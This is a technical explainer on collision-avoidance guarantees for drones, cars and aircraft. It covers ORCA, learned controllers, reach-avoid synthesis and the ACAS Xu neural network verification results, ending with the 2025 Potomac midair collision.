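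At 1.5 m the drones collide, because each moves less than 2 cm sideways in the 0.125 seconds before contact. At 3 m, if each drone accelerates for 0.33 seconds and then holds the velocity that ORCA computed at the start, their centres come within 0.78 m of each other, less than the 1 m they need. The calculation assumed that the drones had the new velocity immediately, but they covered more than a metre of the gap before reaching it. A controller that recomputes many times a second will command a larger correction, which may or may not come in time.

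### What the proof covers

The proof covers discs that change velocity instantly, know each other's positions, velocities and radii exactly, and all follow the rule. If every disc finds a velocity that satisfies all its half-planes, no two collide within *τ*.

Sometimes no such velocity exists, for example when neighbours close in from several sides. ORCA then solves another small linear programme, which loosens all the half-planes equally until one velocity satisfies them. That velocity violates the original constraints as little as possible, but the proof no longer applies to that step. The 2011 paper also considers computing the half-planes as if all agents were stationary. A velocity of zero is then always permitted, so the programme always has a solution, but in dense traffic the agents can block each other permanently.

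Even when a solution exists, it guarantees nothing about the next step. At 1.5 m, the programme for the two drones has a solution, but the drones can't carry it out. ORCA's theorem covers individual solutions, not the closed loop, so roboticists usually class velocity obstacles among the methods without a guarantee.

### Adding the drone's dynamics

Researchers have extended velocity obstacles to vehicles with limited acceleration and to car-like vehicles that can't move sideways. In *A Practical Reachability-Based Collision Avoidance Algorithm for Sampled-Data Systems*, Dabadie, Kaynama and Tomlin point out that one of these extensions plans a chain of straight lines and ignores the robot's physical limits when it turns or changes speed between them. They instead computed a table offline of the commands that keep a ground robot safe from a second robot, steered by a person, whatever that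 pursuer does. The table handles only one pursuer, which already takes three state variables. They also had to add a margin for noise and delay, set at 0.5 m by experiment.

In *RVC-NMPC*, Krátký, Pěnička and colleagues (2025) put ORCA's half-planes inside a model predictive controller, which repeatedly optimises a short sequence of future commands on a model of the drone and applies the first. Earlier combinations recomputed the half-planes for every future point in the sequence, which took so long that they had to use simpler models or lower update rates. Krátký and colleagues compute them once per cycle, from the neighbours' current positions and velocities, and apply them to the whole sequence. They argue that if all of a drone's velocities lie in a half-plane, so does their average, and the drone ends up where it would have been if it had flown at that average throughout. The proof for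 constant velocities therefore carries over to changing ones.

But the argument fails at the start of a manoeuvre, because a drone on a collision course has a velocity outside its half-plane, and a real drone needs time to get inside. Krátký and colleagues let the optimiser violate the half-planes with a penalty, since otherwise it would often find no solution. They also drop each half-plane from the time the two drones should have passed each other, which shortened flights by 11% in simulation. They state that the method has no theoretical guarantee.

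They offer a lot of testing instead. The controller runs at 100 Hz on a small onboard 2 GHz processor. In nine outdoor flights, three drones swapped places across a circle with a radius of 10 m, reaching speeds of about 18 m/s and accelerations of up to 30 m/s², and no two came closer than 1.79 m. In three hours of simulation, ten drones flew 628 km to more than 50,000 random goals inside a 20 × 20 × 1 m space without a collision. The distance between two drones dropped sharply a few times, mostly when a new half-plane appeared while a drone was already accelerating as hard as it could to avoid another drone. The 1.5 m row of the table shows the same problem, but there the constraint arrived late because a goal had changed.

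Krátký and colleagues also compared their controller with HDSM, a planner that has theoretical guarantees theirs lacks but requires every drone to broadcast its planned trajectory. In 100 simulated trials with ten drones each, both avoided all collisions. The drones swapped places in 3.07 seconds with the new controller and 4.46 seconds with HDSM, although HDSM ran in a more forgiving simulator that assumed drones follow their plans perfectly. The drones only had to avoid each other in this test, whereas HDSM can also handle clutter.

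### Errors in what the drones see

In ORCA, each agent makes half of the correction needed to avoid a collision, which is enough only if both agents calculate it from the same data. Snape, van den Berg and colleagues, in *Independent Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots with Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles*, address robots that choose conflicting sides to pass on. They enlarge the velocity-obstacle cone on the wrong side, so that a robot passing there has to make the whole correction itself.

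Measurement error can also go directly into the geometry. Douthwaite, De Freitas and Mihaylova (2017), in *An Interval Approach to Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Collision Avoidance*, replace every reading from a drone's camera and rangefinder with an interval of three standard deviations either way. They then use these intervals in a related geometric method, in which the faster aircraft makes the larger correction. The drone takes evasive action if any value in the intervals would allow a collision. This resembles an overapproximation, but the method loses the guarantee because the drone steers towards the middle of the resulting interval of headings. If no heading avoids all its neighbours, it avoids the nearest neighbour. In simulations at 18 m/s with four updates a second, where a drone flies 4.5 m between updates, the drones avoided collision in 88% and 96% of runs in two scenarios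 and in 91% with several aircraft.

Delayed data harmed collision avoidance more than noisy data in Krátký and colleagues' tests. They simulated 100 flights of four drones for each combination of delay and message rate. The controller worked with delays of up to 50 ms and with as few as ten messages a second. Beyond 100 ms or below ten messages a second, collisions became much more frequent, because a drone could move over 4 m before its neighbours processed its last message. The controller could still handle random errors with a standard deviation of 1 m in position and 2 m/s in velocity. The real drones exchanged data over ordinary Wi-Fi ten times a second, with an average delay of 14 ms, so they flew close to the lowest message rate that had worked in simulation.

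### Learned controllers on real drones

Many recent swarm controllers are neural networks that map sensor readings directly to commands, much like the network for nine cars at an intersection. They are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in simulation and adjusts the network according to a score. The designers include collision avoidance in the score and don't have to assume that neighbours keep their velocity, but they lose the half-planes and the proof based on them.

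Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs*, removed the radio. In their swarm of five drones, only the leader knows the route. The others find their neighbours with a laser scanner and have learned to stay near them without getting too close, so the swarm follows the leader. Flocking programs usually also match the neighbours' average velocity, but Choi and colleagues left this out because the followers cannot tell which drone is the leader, and averaging would mask its turns. The swarm flew among obstacles indoors and outdoors without satellite positioning. Without radio, message delays cannot cause collisions, but the drones also cannot detect a neighbour hidden behind a tree.

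*Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit Using Predictive Spatio-Temporal Observation via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a harder task, in which several drones surround a fleeing one. The network ran on each drone's own computer, and the pursuers encircled their target outdoors among fixed obstacles without a collision. A shared estimate of the target's position made the test easier, because the pursuers did not have to detect the target themselves.

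*LEARN* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) runs on the smallest hardware, six Crazyflies that each weigh 47 g and have a 168 MHz processor and 192 KB of memory. The network sets the thrust of all four rotors directly. It receives the positions and velocities of the two nearest drones, which every drone broadcasts 50 times a second, and distances to obstacles 15 times a second. The drones flew at up to 2 m/s and through gaps of 0.2 m. About 30% of the processor's time stays free, which Chiu and colleagues take from the literature as the margin needed to keep every task on schedule. That margin is a rule of thumb, not a worst-case execution time.

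During training, Chiu and colleagues lowered the score whenever the network's command differed from the command of a control barrier function, a safety filter that takes the drone's acceleration limits into account. They don't run the filter in flight because it needs computing power and exact knowledge of the obstacles. Its guarantee therefore doesn't carry over to the drones. To see whether training with the filter still helps, they trained versions with and without it in simulation. They also varied whether the critic, a second network that judges the first one during training, had a memory. The results below are for drones swapping places in a room full of obstacles.

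| Barrier function in training | Critic with memory | Drones that hit another drone | Drones that hit an obstacle | Runs in which all arrived without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 10.0% | 8.3% | 48% |
| yes | no | 5.8% | 11.8% | 34% |
| no | yes | 26.0% | 21.3% | 14% |
| no | no | 11.5% | 12.5% | 30% |

Training with the barrier function cut the number of drones that hit another drone by more than half if the critic had a memory, and by about half if it didn't. It greatly reduced collisions with obstacles only if the critic had a memory. The version that Chiu and colleagues chose for their flights still lost one simulated drone in ten to a collision with another drone, and one in fifty on the easier task of flying straight across the room.

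## Nine cars at an intersection: a correct planner replaced by a neural network

Chiu and colleagues trained with a barrier function, which evaluates one command at a time. Clement and colleagues instead trained their neural network on complete plans from a slow but correct planner. The network is fast but does not guarantee collision avoidance, and the same is true of reciprocal velocity obstacles, the method they compare it with.

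In the traffic problem, one central controller knows every car's position and speed and guides up to nine cars along three fixed routes. The routes share some sections of road, and cars travel some of these in both directions. Cars cannot overtake, so the controller only sets their speeds. Cars that follow one another must keep a safety distance *ε*, and two cars must never face each other on the same section.

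### Deciding who goes first

If two routes with three cars each share a section, the cars can use it in 20 different orders, because the order within each route is fixed. Three such sections allow up to 8,000 combinations of orders, although in some combinations the orders contradict each other.

Clement and colleagues search these orders with timed automata, which also control the lane changes in Hilscher's model. They add stopwatches, which are clocks that can pause, and use one to measure each car's progress along its route. The car drives at one nominal speed while its stopwatch runs and stands still while the stopwatch is paused, switching between the two instantly.

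Each shared section has its own automaton. When a car enters, the section closes for *ε* time units, then opens to cars going the same way. It opens to all cars *L* + *ε* time units after the car entered, where *L* is the section's length. Most sections in the test network are 30 units long, so with a safety distance of 3 units, a following car can enter 3 time units after the car ahead, but an oncoming car has to wait 33. Queues record the order in which cars arrive at a section, so waiting cars cannot overtake each other.

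A search program tries the possible sequences of waiting and driving and keeps the fastest complete plan. It abandons any sequence that could not beat the best plan so far even if every car drove the rest of its route without stopping. No program can always determine whether a goal is reachable for stopwatch automata in general, but this is possible for the restricted class that includes Clement and colleagues' model. They wrote their own search because no existing tool handled stopwatches, queues and fastest plans together.

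### Adding acceleration limits

No real car can follow a plan in which cars stop dead. Clement and colleagues therefore pass the plan to a constraint solver, a program that looks for numbers that satisfy a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. The solver divides time into equal steps and has to find one speed per car and step. A solved case lasts 64 steps on average, which makes 576 unknown speeds for nine cars. The conditions are:

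- speeds stay within their limits and change from step to step by no more than the cars can accelerate or brake
- cars enter and leave sections in the order that the automata found
- cars on a shared section stay more than *ε* apart
- each car reaches each section at most *p* time units later than in the automata's plan

A small *p* leaves the solver less to search but can rule out every plan that the cars could drive.

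The resulting plan is correct in a discrete-time model. Each car's speed is constant within a step, so the gap between two cars on a section changes at a constant rate. If the gap exceeds *ε* at both ends of the step, it exceeds *ε* throughout. But real cars can't change speed instantly. The solver also compares the order of events only at step boundaries, so two events within the same step may happen in either order. The safety distance has to be large enough to cover both errors.

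Clement and colleagues describe the plans as time-optimal, but the solver only looks for the fastest plan that keeps the automata's order. A different order might be faster when acceleration is taken into account.

### Training on the planner's solutions

The planner, which combines the automata and the constraint solver, took about 15 seconds on average to solve a case on a laptop processor. Some cases took less than a second and others several minutes, and the planner timed out after 900 seconds. It solved about 15% of the random starting situations. Clement and colleagues collected 2,749 solved cases with 176,913 steps in total. At an average of 15 seconds each, these took over 11 hours to compute, not counting failed attempts.

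The network receives 720 numbers that describe which cars are on which section and how fast they are driving, and it returns nine accelerations. It has three hidden layers of 256 units and about 318,000 weights, so each decision takes about 318,000 multiplications, whatever the traffic. An ordinary processor does this in well under a millisecond, and the worst-case execution time is easy to bound.

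In training, the network gets 2,000 points when all cars have arrived. It loses 100 points, and the episode ends, if two cars come closer than the safety distance or face each other on the same section. Small rewards at every step encourage high speed and large gaps. The learning algorithm can use stored steps from any controller, so Clement and colleagues filled the store with the planner's solutions before training began. They also added a term that rewards the network for imitating the stored commands.

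Five networks started from the planner's solutions and five started from scratch. Each trained for 3 million steps, which took two to two and a half hours. The networks that started from scratch never solved a case. The others matched the planner's 15% after 250,000 steps and solved about 35% of cases on average by the end. Imitating a correct planner and then improving by reinforcement learning is an established approach. *Where Paths Collide* (2025), a survey of path planning for many robots, traces it back to 2019.

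The networks trained from scratch lacked both the planner's solutions and the imitation term, so the comparison does not separate the effects of the two. This probably matters little, because without the planner's solutions the networks would have had nothing useful to imitate. The 2,000 points come only after every car has arrived, which almost never happens by chance.

### What 15% and 35% measure

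Clement and colleagues generated the starting situations at random without checking that they could be solved. Each car is present with a probability of 80%, so all nine take part in only 13% of the cases. The cars start at least a safety distance apart, but some may be driving so fast that they violate it after one step whatever the controller does. Nobody knows how many cases have a solution, so the success rates don't show how close either method comes to the best possible.

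However, if the network solves 35% of the cases, the planner missed an existing solution in at least 20% of all cases. Some of these failures may be timeouts. In others, the constraint solver may have been unable to turn the automata's order into a drivable plan, and Clement and colleagues don't describe a step that then tries a different order.

The planner and the network also fail differently. When the planner fails, it returns no plan. The network always returns nine accelerations, and a failed episode ends in one of three ways:

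- two cars come closer than the safety distance, which Clement and colleagues count as a collision even if the cars don't touch
- two cars face each other on the same section
- some car has still not arrived after 85 steps

The network failed in 65% of episodes, but the paper doesn't report how many of those failures were collisions and how many were timeouts. If they were all timeouts, the network would be a safe controller that often gets stuck, but if they were all collisions, it would be useless on a road.

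*Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2026) reports no collisions for its learned controller in evaluation, compared with 35 and 31 for two other learned controllers. The reported success rates imply 100 runs for each. This is a good result, but a controller that crashes in 3% of runs would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing 100 runs without a collision.

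### Getting part of the guarantee back

The network learned from the planner which car should go first, something the networks trained from scratch never learned. But replacing the planner with the network removed the proof that the cars stay apart, the planner's optimality, and the warning when no plan is available.

In this model, a simple check could restore the proof. Nothing in the model is random, and the controller moves every car, so each starting situation has only one possible future under a given network. Simulating that future takes at most 85 decisions, or about 27 million multiplications, which a processor finishes in milliseconds. If the simulation breaks no rule, it is a proof for that start. If the cars carried out only plans that passed, they would have the same guarantee as with the planner, provided that the simulation also checked the acceleration limits. On the reported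 figures, the guarantee would cover about 35% of the cases instead of 15%. Clement and colleagues did not try this. In the remaining cases, the cars would still need a fallback, such as stopping before the shared sections, but some start too fast to stop in time.

In *Accelerating Time-Optimal Trajectory Planning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Le and Malikopoulos (2025) use a neural network to speed up a solver, but the solver still checks the constraints. In their simulated intersection, each car's motion through a 250 m zone depends only on its exit time. For each car in turn, the solver tries exit times from the earliest upwards until the motion satisfies every constraint, including a two-second gap where paths cross. With more cars, this search becomes too slow to repeat at every time step, so they trained the network to predict the solver's answer. They write that the network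 cannot control the cars directly because its trajectories may violate the constraints, so the solver starts its search at the predicted time.

Using the neural network roughly halved the computing time, and average travel times stayed within 2% of those with the original solver. The program still runs the check, but if no exit time passes, it returns the trajectory with the latest exit time, even though that trajectory failed. The speed-up is also a measured average, which doesn't bound the worst-case computing time.

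Checking one move at a time can be enough for slow robots. In *PRIMAL3*, He, Duhan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to steer up to 100,000 simulated robots on a grid, with a search-based planner that stepped in during training wherever the network was unsure. In operation, the network runs without the planner, and a rule-based procedure alters the proposed moves until no two robots collide. On random maps, this succeeded about as often as the best search-based planners. The single-move check works because a robot on a grid can always stand still at the next step, so a safe move never makes a later collision unavoidable. A car at 20 m/s can't stop within one step. He and colleagues note that such a procedure does not guarantee progress, since the robots can keep blocking each other.

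### Computing the guarantee during the flight

Gleirscher and Hönnecke (2025) instead avoided learning in *A Parametric Model for Near-Optimal Online Synthesis with Robust Reach-Avoid Guarantees*. They cite Clement and colleagues' paper as an example of the incomplete or missing guarantees that come with reinforcement learning. Their program constructs a controller for a delivery drone while the drone operates, one route segment at a time. The controller has a reach-avoid guarantee, meaning the drone reaches the goal region and avoids all obstacles on the way.

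The program treats the flight as a game against the wind on a grid of positions and velocities. It works backwards from the goal and computes for each state *x* and time step *k* the cost of the rest of the flight in the worst case:

*V*(*x*, *k*) = min over *u*, max over *d* of [ *L*(*x*, *u*, *d*) + *V*(*x′*, *k* + 1) ]

Here *u* is the drone's acceleration, *d* is the gust, *L* is the cost of the step and *x′* is the next state. A move that hits an obstacle gets the maximum cost. If *V* stays below the maximum, the drone can reach the goal safely in any wind within the limits. The drone can accelerate in 26 directions or not at all, and the wind can blow from four directions or not at all, which makes 135 combinations per state and step.

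To keep the grid small, the program covers only a box around the next segment and enlarges the box if it finds no solution. The computation still takes a long time in the simulated scenarios.

| Scenario | Largest grid | Longest single computation | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| random obstacles | 65 million states | 6 min 54 s | 5.8 GiB |
| small yard | 105 million states | 25 min 38 s | 20.1 GiB |
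| industrial area, 200 × 250 m | 108 million states | 47 min 58 s | 37.4 GiB |
| streets, 400 × 450 m | 172 million states | 51 min 11 s | 36.2 GiB |

Gleirscher and Hönnecke state that the method cannot yet be used in fast settings such as autonomous driving. They expect that parallel computing and coarser grids could make it at least a hundred times faster, with some loss of precision. A hundredfold speedup would cut the longest computation to about 31 seconds. A drone can hover at a waypoint until its next controller is ready, but a car at 20 m/s would travel over 600 m in that time.

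The companion paper, *Solvability of Approximate Reach-Avoid Games* (Gleirscher, 2025), states that the drone is guaranteed to reach the next waypoint region within a fixed number of steps and without a collision, even if it reacts to each gust one step late. The guarantee requires a tube of free space along the route, wide enough for the drift during that delay, and thrust strong enough to cancel any gust. The proof uses induction backwards from the goal, like the computation. It needs a repair because one of its lemmas is false as printed. According to the lemma, *V* strictly falls when the drone has more time, but *V* can already be zero inside the goal region.

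The model also treats the drone as a point that moves between whole-number positions and contains no moving obstacles. If another aircraft approached, a separate supervisor would have to interrupt the controller and fly an evasive manoeuvre. The simulations did not include such a supervisor.

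## ACAS Xu: from an offline table to neural networks that failed verification

Gleirscher and Hönnecke's program works backwards from the goal while the drone hovers and waits. The designers of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, did a similar computation once, offline, and stored the results in a table for use in flight. ACAS X averages over everything that might happen next, whereas Gleirscher and Hönnecke's formula uses the worst gust. This keeps false alarms rare, but the table comes without a proof that it prevents every collision.

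ACAS X is meant to replace TCAS II, the system in today's airliners. *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, describes its main versions. ACAS Xa, for large crewed aircraft, tells pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, sends turn commands to remote pilots.

### A table built from probabilities

The designers model an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which every action leads to several possible next states, each with a known probability. Every step also has a cost. It is very high for a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically, and low for an advisory that disturbs the pilot. Dynamic programming starts at the end of the encounter and works back, computing for each state *s* and advisory *a*

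*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · min over *a′* of *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

*C* is the cost of the step, and *P* is the probability that the next state is *s′*. The sum runs over all possible next states. *Q* is the expected cost of the rest of the encounter if the aircraft gets advisory *a* now and the best advisories afterwards.

The early ACAS Xu table has seven state variables: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically, and the previous advisory. Including the previous advisory discourages the system from changing its advisory every second. The grid has 120 million points, each with a score for five advisories, for a total of 600 million scores. The advisories are a strong or weak turn to the left or right, and "clear of conflict", which commands no turn. In flight, a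 filter estimates the state from noisy sensor readings, and the program looks up the nearest grid point and issues the advisory with the lowest score.

### Low risk and guaranteed safety

Because of this averaging, the table sometimes recommends doing nothing even when turning would be safer. Suppose a near mid-air collision costs 10,000 points and a turn command costs 1. If turning cuts the probability of a collision from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, the expected cost falls from 3 points to 2, and the table recommends the turn. If turning cuts the probability from 0.8 to 0.3 in 10,000, the expected cost rises from 0.8 to 1.3 points, and the table recommends doing nothing. The designers want this because pilots stop trusting a system that intervenes too often, as with the F-16's automatic pull-ups.

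The usual measure of success is also an average. Engineers simulate a large set of realistic encounters with and without the system and count the near mid-air collisions. In studies by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), ACAS Xa improved safety by 20% over TCAS II and gave 65% fewer alerts. A system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions in encounters that would otherwise have ended safely, as long as it prevents more than it causes. Worst-case tables like those used by the quadrotor teams below have no such trade-off.

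*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) identifies the positions and speeds from which each vertical advisory is safe, a guarantee that an average does not provide. It proves the result with a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches. The proof uses no probabilities, but it assumes that the two aircraft approach each other at a constant horizontal speed and that the pilot follows the advisory with at least a certain acceleration.

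The core of the argument is a short calculation. Suppose both aircraft fly level at the same height, and ACAS X issues one an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft per minute, or 25 ft/s. If the pilot reacts at once and accelerates upwards at a quarter of the force of gravity, about 8 ft/s², the aircraft reaches 25 ft/s after 3.1 seconds and has gained 39 ft. It gains another 61 ft in the next 2.4 seconds, so it is 100 ft above the intruder and clear of it after about 5.6 seconds. If the aircraft close at 1,000 ft/s, the advisory is safe when they are at least about 6,050 ft apart, including the 500 ft of horizontal separation they must keep. A pilot who takes five seconds to react needs 11,050 ft.

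Such a region can be used to test the table. If the table recommends an advisory outside that advisory's safe region, the discrepancy needs an explanation. Jeannin and colleagues ran this comparison on the version of ACAS X then under development and found cases where its advice conflicted with their theorem. The theorem covers only single advisories in a simple geometry, so it does not prove that the full table is safe.

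### Forty-five networks in place of one table

The first ACAS Xu tables needed hundreds of gigabytes. The designers cut them to about 2 GB by deleting entries where neighbouring values hardly differ, but that may still be too much for certified aircraft computers. Julian, Lopez and colleagues therefore proposed in 2016 to replace the table with neural networks that approximate its scores.

They trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network takes the other five state variables and returns five scores. It has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and 13,305 weights. All 45 networks together have about 600,000 weights, a thousandth of the 600 million numbers in the table. The memory saved depends on how precisely the computer stores each number, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues put the networks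 at 5 MB. Only one network runs at a time, so each decision takes about 13,000 multiplications and easily meets a deadline of one second.

An engineer can check a table entry by entry, but a network also returns scores for inputs between the grid points it was trained on, and the possible inputs are too many to list. The ACAS Xu networks were small, realistic and public, and they soon became the standard benchmark for programs that verify neural networks.

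### Single answers and closed loops

Most of this work checked one answer at a time. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) lists ten properties that the networks should have. For example, if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the networks must command a turn. Each of a network's 300 neurons either passes its input on or returns zero, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of neuron states, and the verification program has to rule out whole groups of them at once.

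However, even a network with all ten properties can steer an aircraft into a collision. Turning is a correct response to an intruder ahead, but a left turn followed a few seconds later by a right turn may bring the aircraft back to where it would have been without turning. A proof that the system avoids collisions therefore has to cover the closed loop.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues analysed ten closed-loop encounters, including a head-on approach, a tail chase and intruders closing from either side. They started with a small set of positions for the ego aircraft and computed overapproximations of its reachable set, splitting the set whenever different states in it would receive different advisories. The aircraft stayed apart in all ten encounters. In the tail chase, uncertainty in both position coordinates made the sets keep splitting until the computer ran out of memory, so they allowed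 uncertainty in only one. The proofs cover only the ten small starting sets, which are a tiny part of the range in which the system has to work.

### Working backwards from every collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to cover the whole range. They assumed conditions that favor the system, with perfect sensors, an ego aircraft that follows each advisory immediately and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. The ego aircraft flies at 100 to 1,200 ft/s and the intruder at up to 1,200 ft/s. A network issues a new advisory once a second. The encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft (about 18.5 km) apart, the distance at which the system switches on.

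Their method has four steps.

1. They round the state. Positions, speeds and headings fall into cells, and every state in a cell gets the advisory that the network returns for one representative point. Checking the network then only requires running it once per cell, whatever its size or structure. The result is a slightly different controller, the rounded system.
2. They cover every possible collision with cells. Since only relative positions matter, they place the intruder at the origin flying east. With cells of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, the collisions need 4 cells for position, 11 for the ego aircraft's speed, 12 for the intruder's speed and 240 for heading. Each can occur with five previous advisories, in level flight or with changing altitude, which makes 1,267,200 cases.
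3. They go back one second at a time. If the aircraft collide during a strong left turn, the ego aircraft pointed three degrees further right one second earlier, and both aircraft were one second of flight further back. The program computes this earlier set of states exactly, because for a fixed turn rate the equations of motion are linear. It then runs the networks on every cell that the set touches and keeps only the cells in which a strong left turn really is the advisory. If no cells remain, no path leads to this collision. If a remaining cell lies more than 60,760 ft from the intruder, the program has found a complete path from a permitted start to a collision.
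4. They replay any such path on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft still collide, the counterexample is genuine. If not, they halve one of the cell sizes and start again.

The last step resembles replaying spurious paths on the braking car's grid, but an aircraft could use the rounded system as its controller. The only question is whether the original controller behaves the same way.

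Working backwards requires far fewer cells. Four 500 ft cells cover the positions that count as a collision, while covering every position within 60,760 ft would take about 46,000. Most backward paths also end quickly, because in most states near a collision the networks would have issued a different advisory.

Bak and Tran prove that the rounded system is safe if the program finds no path for any case. They also prove that repeated refinement must end with either such a proof or a collision in the original system. A proof for the rounded system does not carry over to the original networks, so an aircraft would have to round its measurements in flight to benefit from it. This rounding takes almost no computing time but may make the advisories slightly worse.

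The proof also doesn't cover the time between the program's collision checks, which are one second apart. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 ft/s cover twice the width of the forbidden circle between checks, so they could pass through it unnoticed. Bak and Tran write that enlarging the sets would extend the method to continuous time, but they did not do this.

### Collisions within a minute

The program usually found a path to a collision in the rounded system in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. When Bak and Tran replayed the paths on the original networks, the aircraft also collided.

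In one of these encounters, the networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ego aircraft is slow and the two still collide. Bak and Tran suggest switching the system on earlier or adding an advisory not to turn. A different sequence of advisories would have kept the aircraft apart even at that low speed. An aircraft that flies at 100 ft/s and turns at 3 degrees per second moves 500 ft sideways in about 14 seconds, while a head-on intruder at 1,200 ft/s needs more than 45 seconds to arrive from the edge of the range.

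The second encounter is worse because there would have been no collision without the system. A faster intruder comes up from behind while the ego aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's straight path. The networks then command a turn that takes the ego aircraft back into that path. An average over many simulated encounters can hide a case like this.

In a third, which lasts 159 seconds, the intruder flies at only 390 ft/s. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn as the intruder passes directly behind the ego aircraft. The angle that describes the intruder's direction then jumps from −180 to +180 degrees, so the network receives a very different input even though the aircraft's situation has barely changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

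Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, so their results don't show whether the collisions come from the compression or were already possible with the table, which was designed to accept some risk. The networks also belong to an early prototype, so the collisions do not automatically carry over to systems built to the published ACAS Xu standard, which the standards organisation RTCA (2024) dates to December 2020.

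### Where the rounded system is safe

Many of the collisions involved a slow ego aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the ego aircraft at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. With cells of 250 ft, 50 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, they proved the rounded system is safe at these speeds. The proof took about 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases, the slowest of which took 63 seconds.

This result is strong, but it covers a range of little practical use, roughly 1,100 to 1,300 km/h, which is faster than airliners fly. The proof failed for 950 to 1,000 ft/s, and refining the cells led to a collision in the original networks with the ego aircraft at 964 ft/s. The collision occurred only with changing altitude. In level flight, the rounded system was safe at these speeds too.

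Bak and Tran also compared their method with an earlier one that had proved a simplified relative of ACAS Xu safe. The simplified system had smaller networks and two aircraft flying at fixed speeds of 200 and 185 ft/s. The earlier proof divided the states into 74 million parts and took 227 CPU hours. For the same two speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded version of the larger networks safe in 60.6 seconds.

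The two times are in different units, because 60.6 seconds is elapsed time on a machine with 128 virtual processors. If all of them were busy throughout, the proof used about 2.2 CPU hours, roughly a hundred times less than the earlier method. But the earlier method proves more, since it covers the networks themselves without rounding and can allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and slow pilots. A failed proof with that method is not very informative, because the reported collision may be spurious.

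### What simulation would have found

Engineers had tested the networks with 1.5 million simulated encounters that included sensor noise and realistic manoeuvres. They estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about 1 in 10,000, but this figure does not separate those caused by noise from those caused by the networks. Bak and Tran ran the same number of simulations under their own ideal assumptions, with starting states drawn evenly from the whole range, and repeated the experiment a hundred times.

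| | Level flight | Changing altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of unsafe paths in 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ego aircraft in any unsafe path, all 150 million simulations | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Ego aircraft's speed in an unsafe path found by working backwards | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

With changing altitude, the hundred batches together contained about seven unsafe paths, so at least 93 batches contained none. An engineer who ran a single batch of 1.5 million simulations would probably have concluded that the system was safe. Random simulation rarely finds these paths because the starting state must also have exactly the right time until vertical separation is lost.

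In level flight, simulation did find unsafe paths, but only in one corner of the speed range. In those paths the ego aircraft flew at 133 ft/s on average and the intruder at 998 ft/s (the paper's text swaps these figures). A designer who saw only these cases might have wrongly concluded that the system is safe when the ego aircraft flies above, say, 500 ft/s.

The rates in the table show how easily random sampling can miss a failure that a search backwards from the collisions finds in a minute. They are not accident rates, because real aircraft do not fly at every combination of speeds equally often, and real intruders turn.

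### Verification after 2022

The counterexamples show that the 45 original networks are not safe over their full range. Any later safety proof therefore has to cover only part of that range, a modified system or different networks.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) studied networks for vertical advisories, a simpler benchmark from the same family. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, they start from a proved rule about which commands are safe in which states, much like the safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues, and check that the network only issues commands the rule permits. Checking single answers is enough here because the proof of the rule already covers the aircraft's motion, so a network that follows the rule at every step is safe for an unlimited time. They proved this for some scenarios. In others the networks violated the rule, and they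 computed a complete list of the regions where that happens.

The result depends on having a rule with a proof. The calculation is short for vertical manoeuvres against an intruder in steady flight, as in the climb example. Turning encounters with variable speeds, as in ACAS Xu, have more variables and more complicated geometry.

### ACAS X in 2026

On 29 January 2025, an airliner and a US Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the airliner's TCAS II alerted the crew to nearby traffic about 20 seconds before the collision but never told them to climb or descend. The system worked as designed, because it suppresses such instructions below 900 ft when an aircraft descends and below 1,100 ft when it climbs.

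Engineers chose the cut-off to prevent nuisance alerts, because aircraft waiting on the ground for take-off kept triggering instructions in aircraft about to land. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which removes much of this problem, but nobody adjusted the cut-off.

ACAS Xa has the same cut-off altitudes. When the NTSB simulated the accident with ACAS Xa on board the airliner, the traffic announcement came 8 seconds earlier, but there was still no instruction to climb or descend. With the cut-off lowered to 300 ft, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90%. This figure comes from simulations of a single accident and assumes that the crew follows the instruction. It does not measure how many extra alerts a lower cut-off would cause at busy airports.

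No proof about the advisories would have helped here, because Jeannin and colleagues' theorem applies only when the system issues an advisory. The cut-off, a rule outside the table, disabled advisories at the altitude where the aircraft met.

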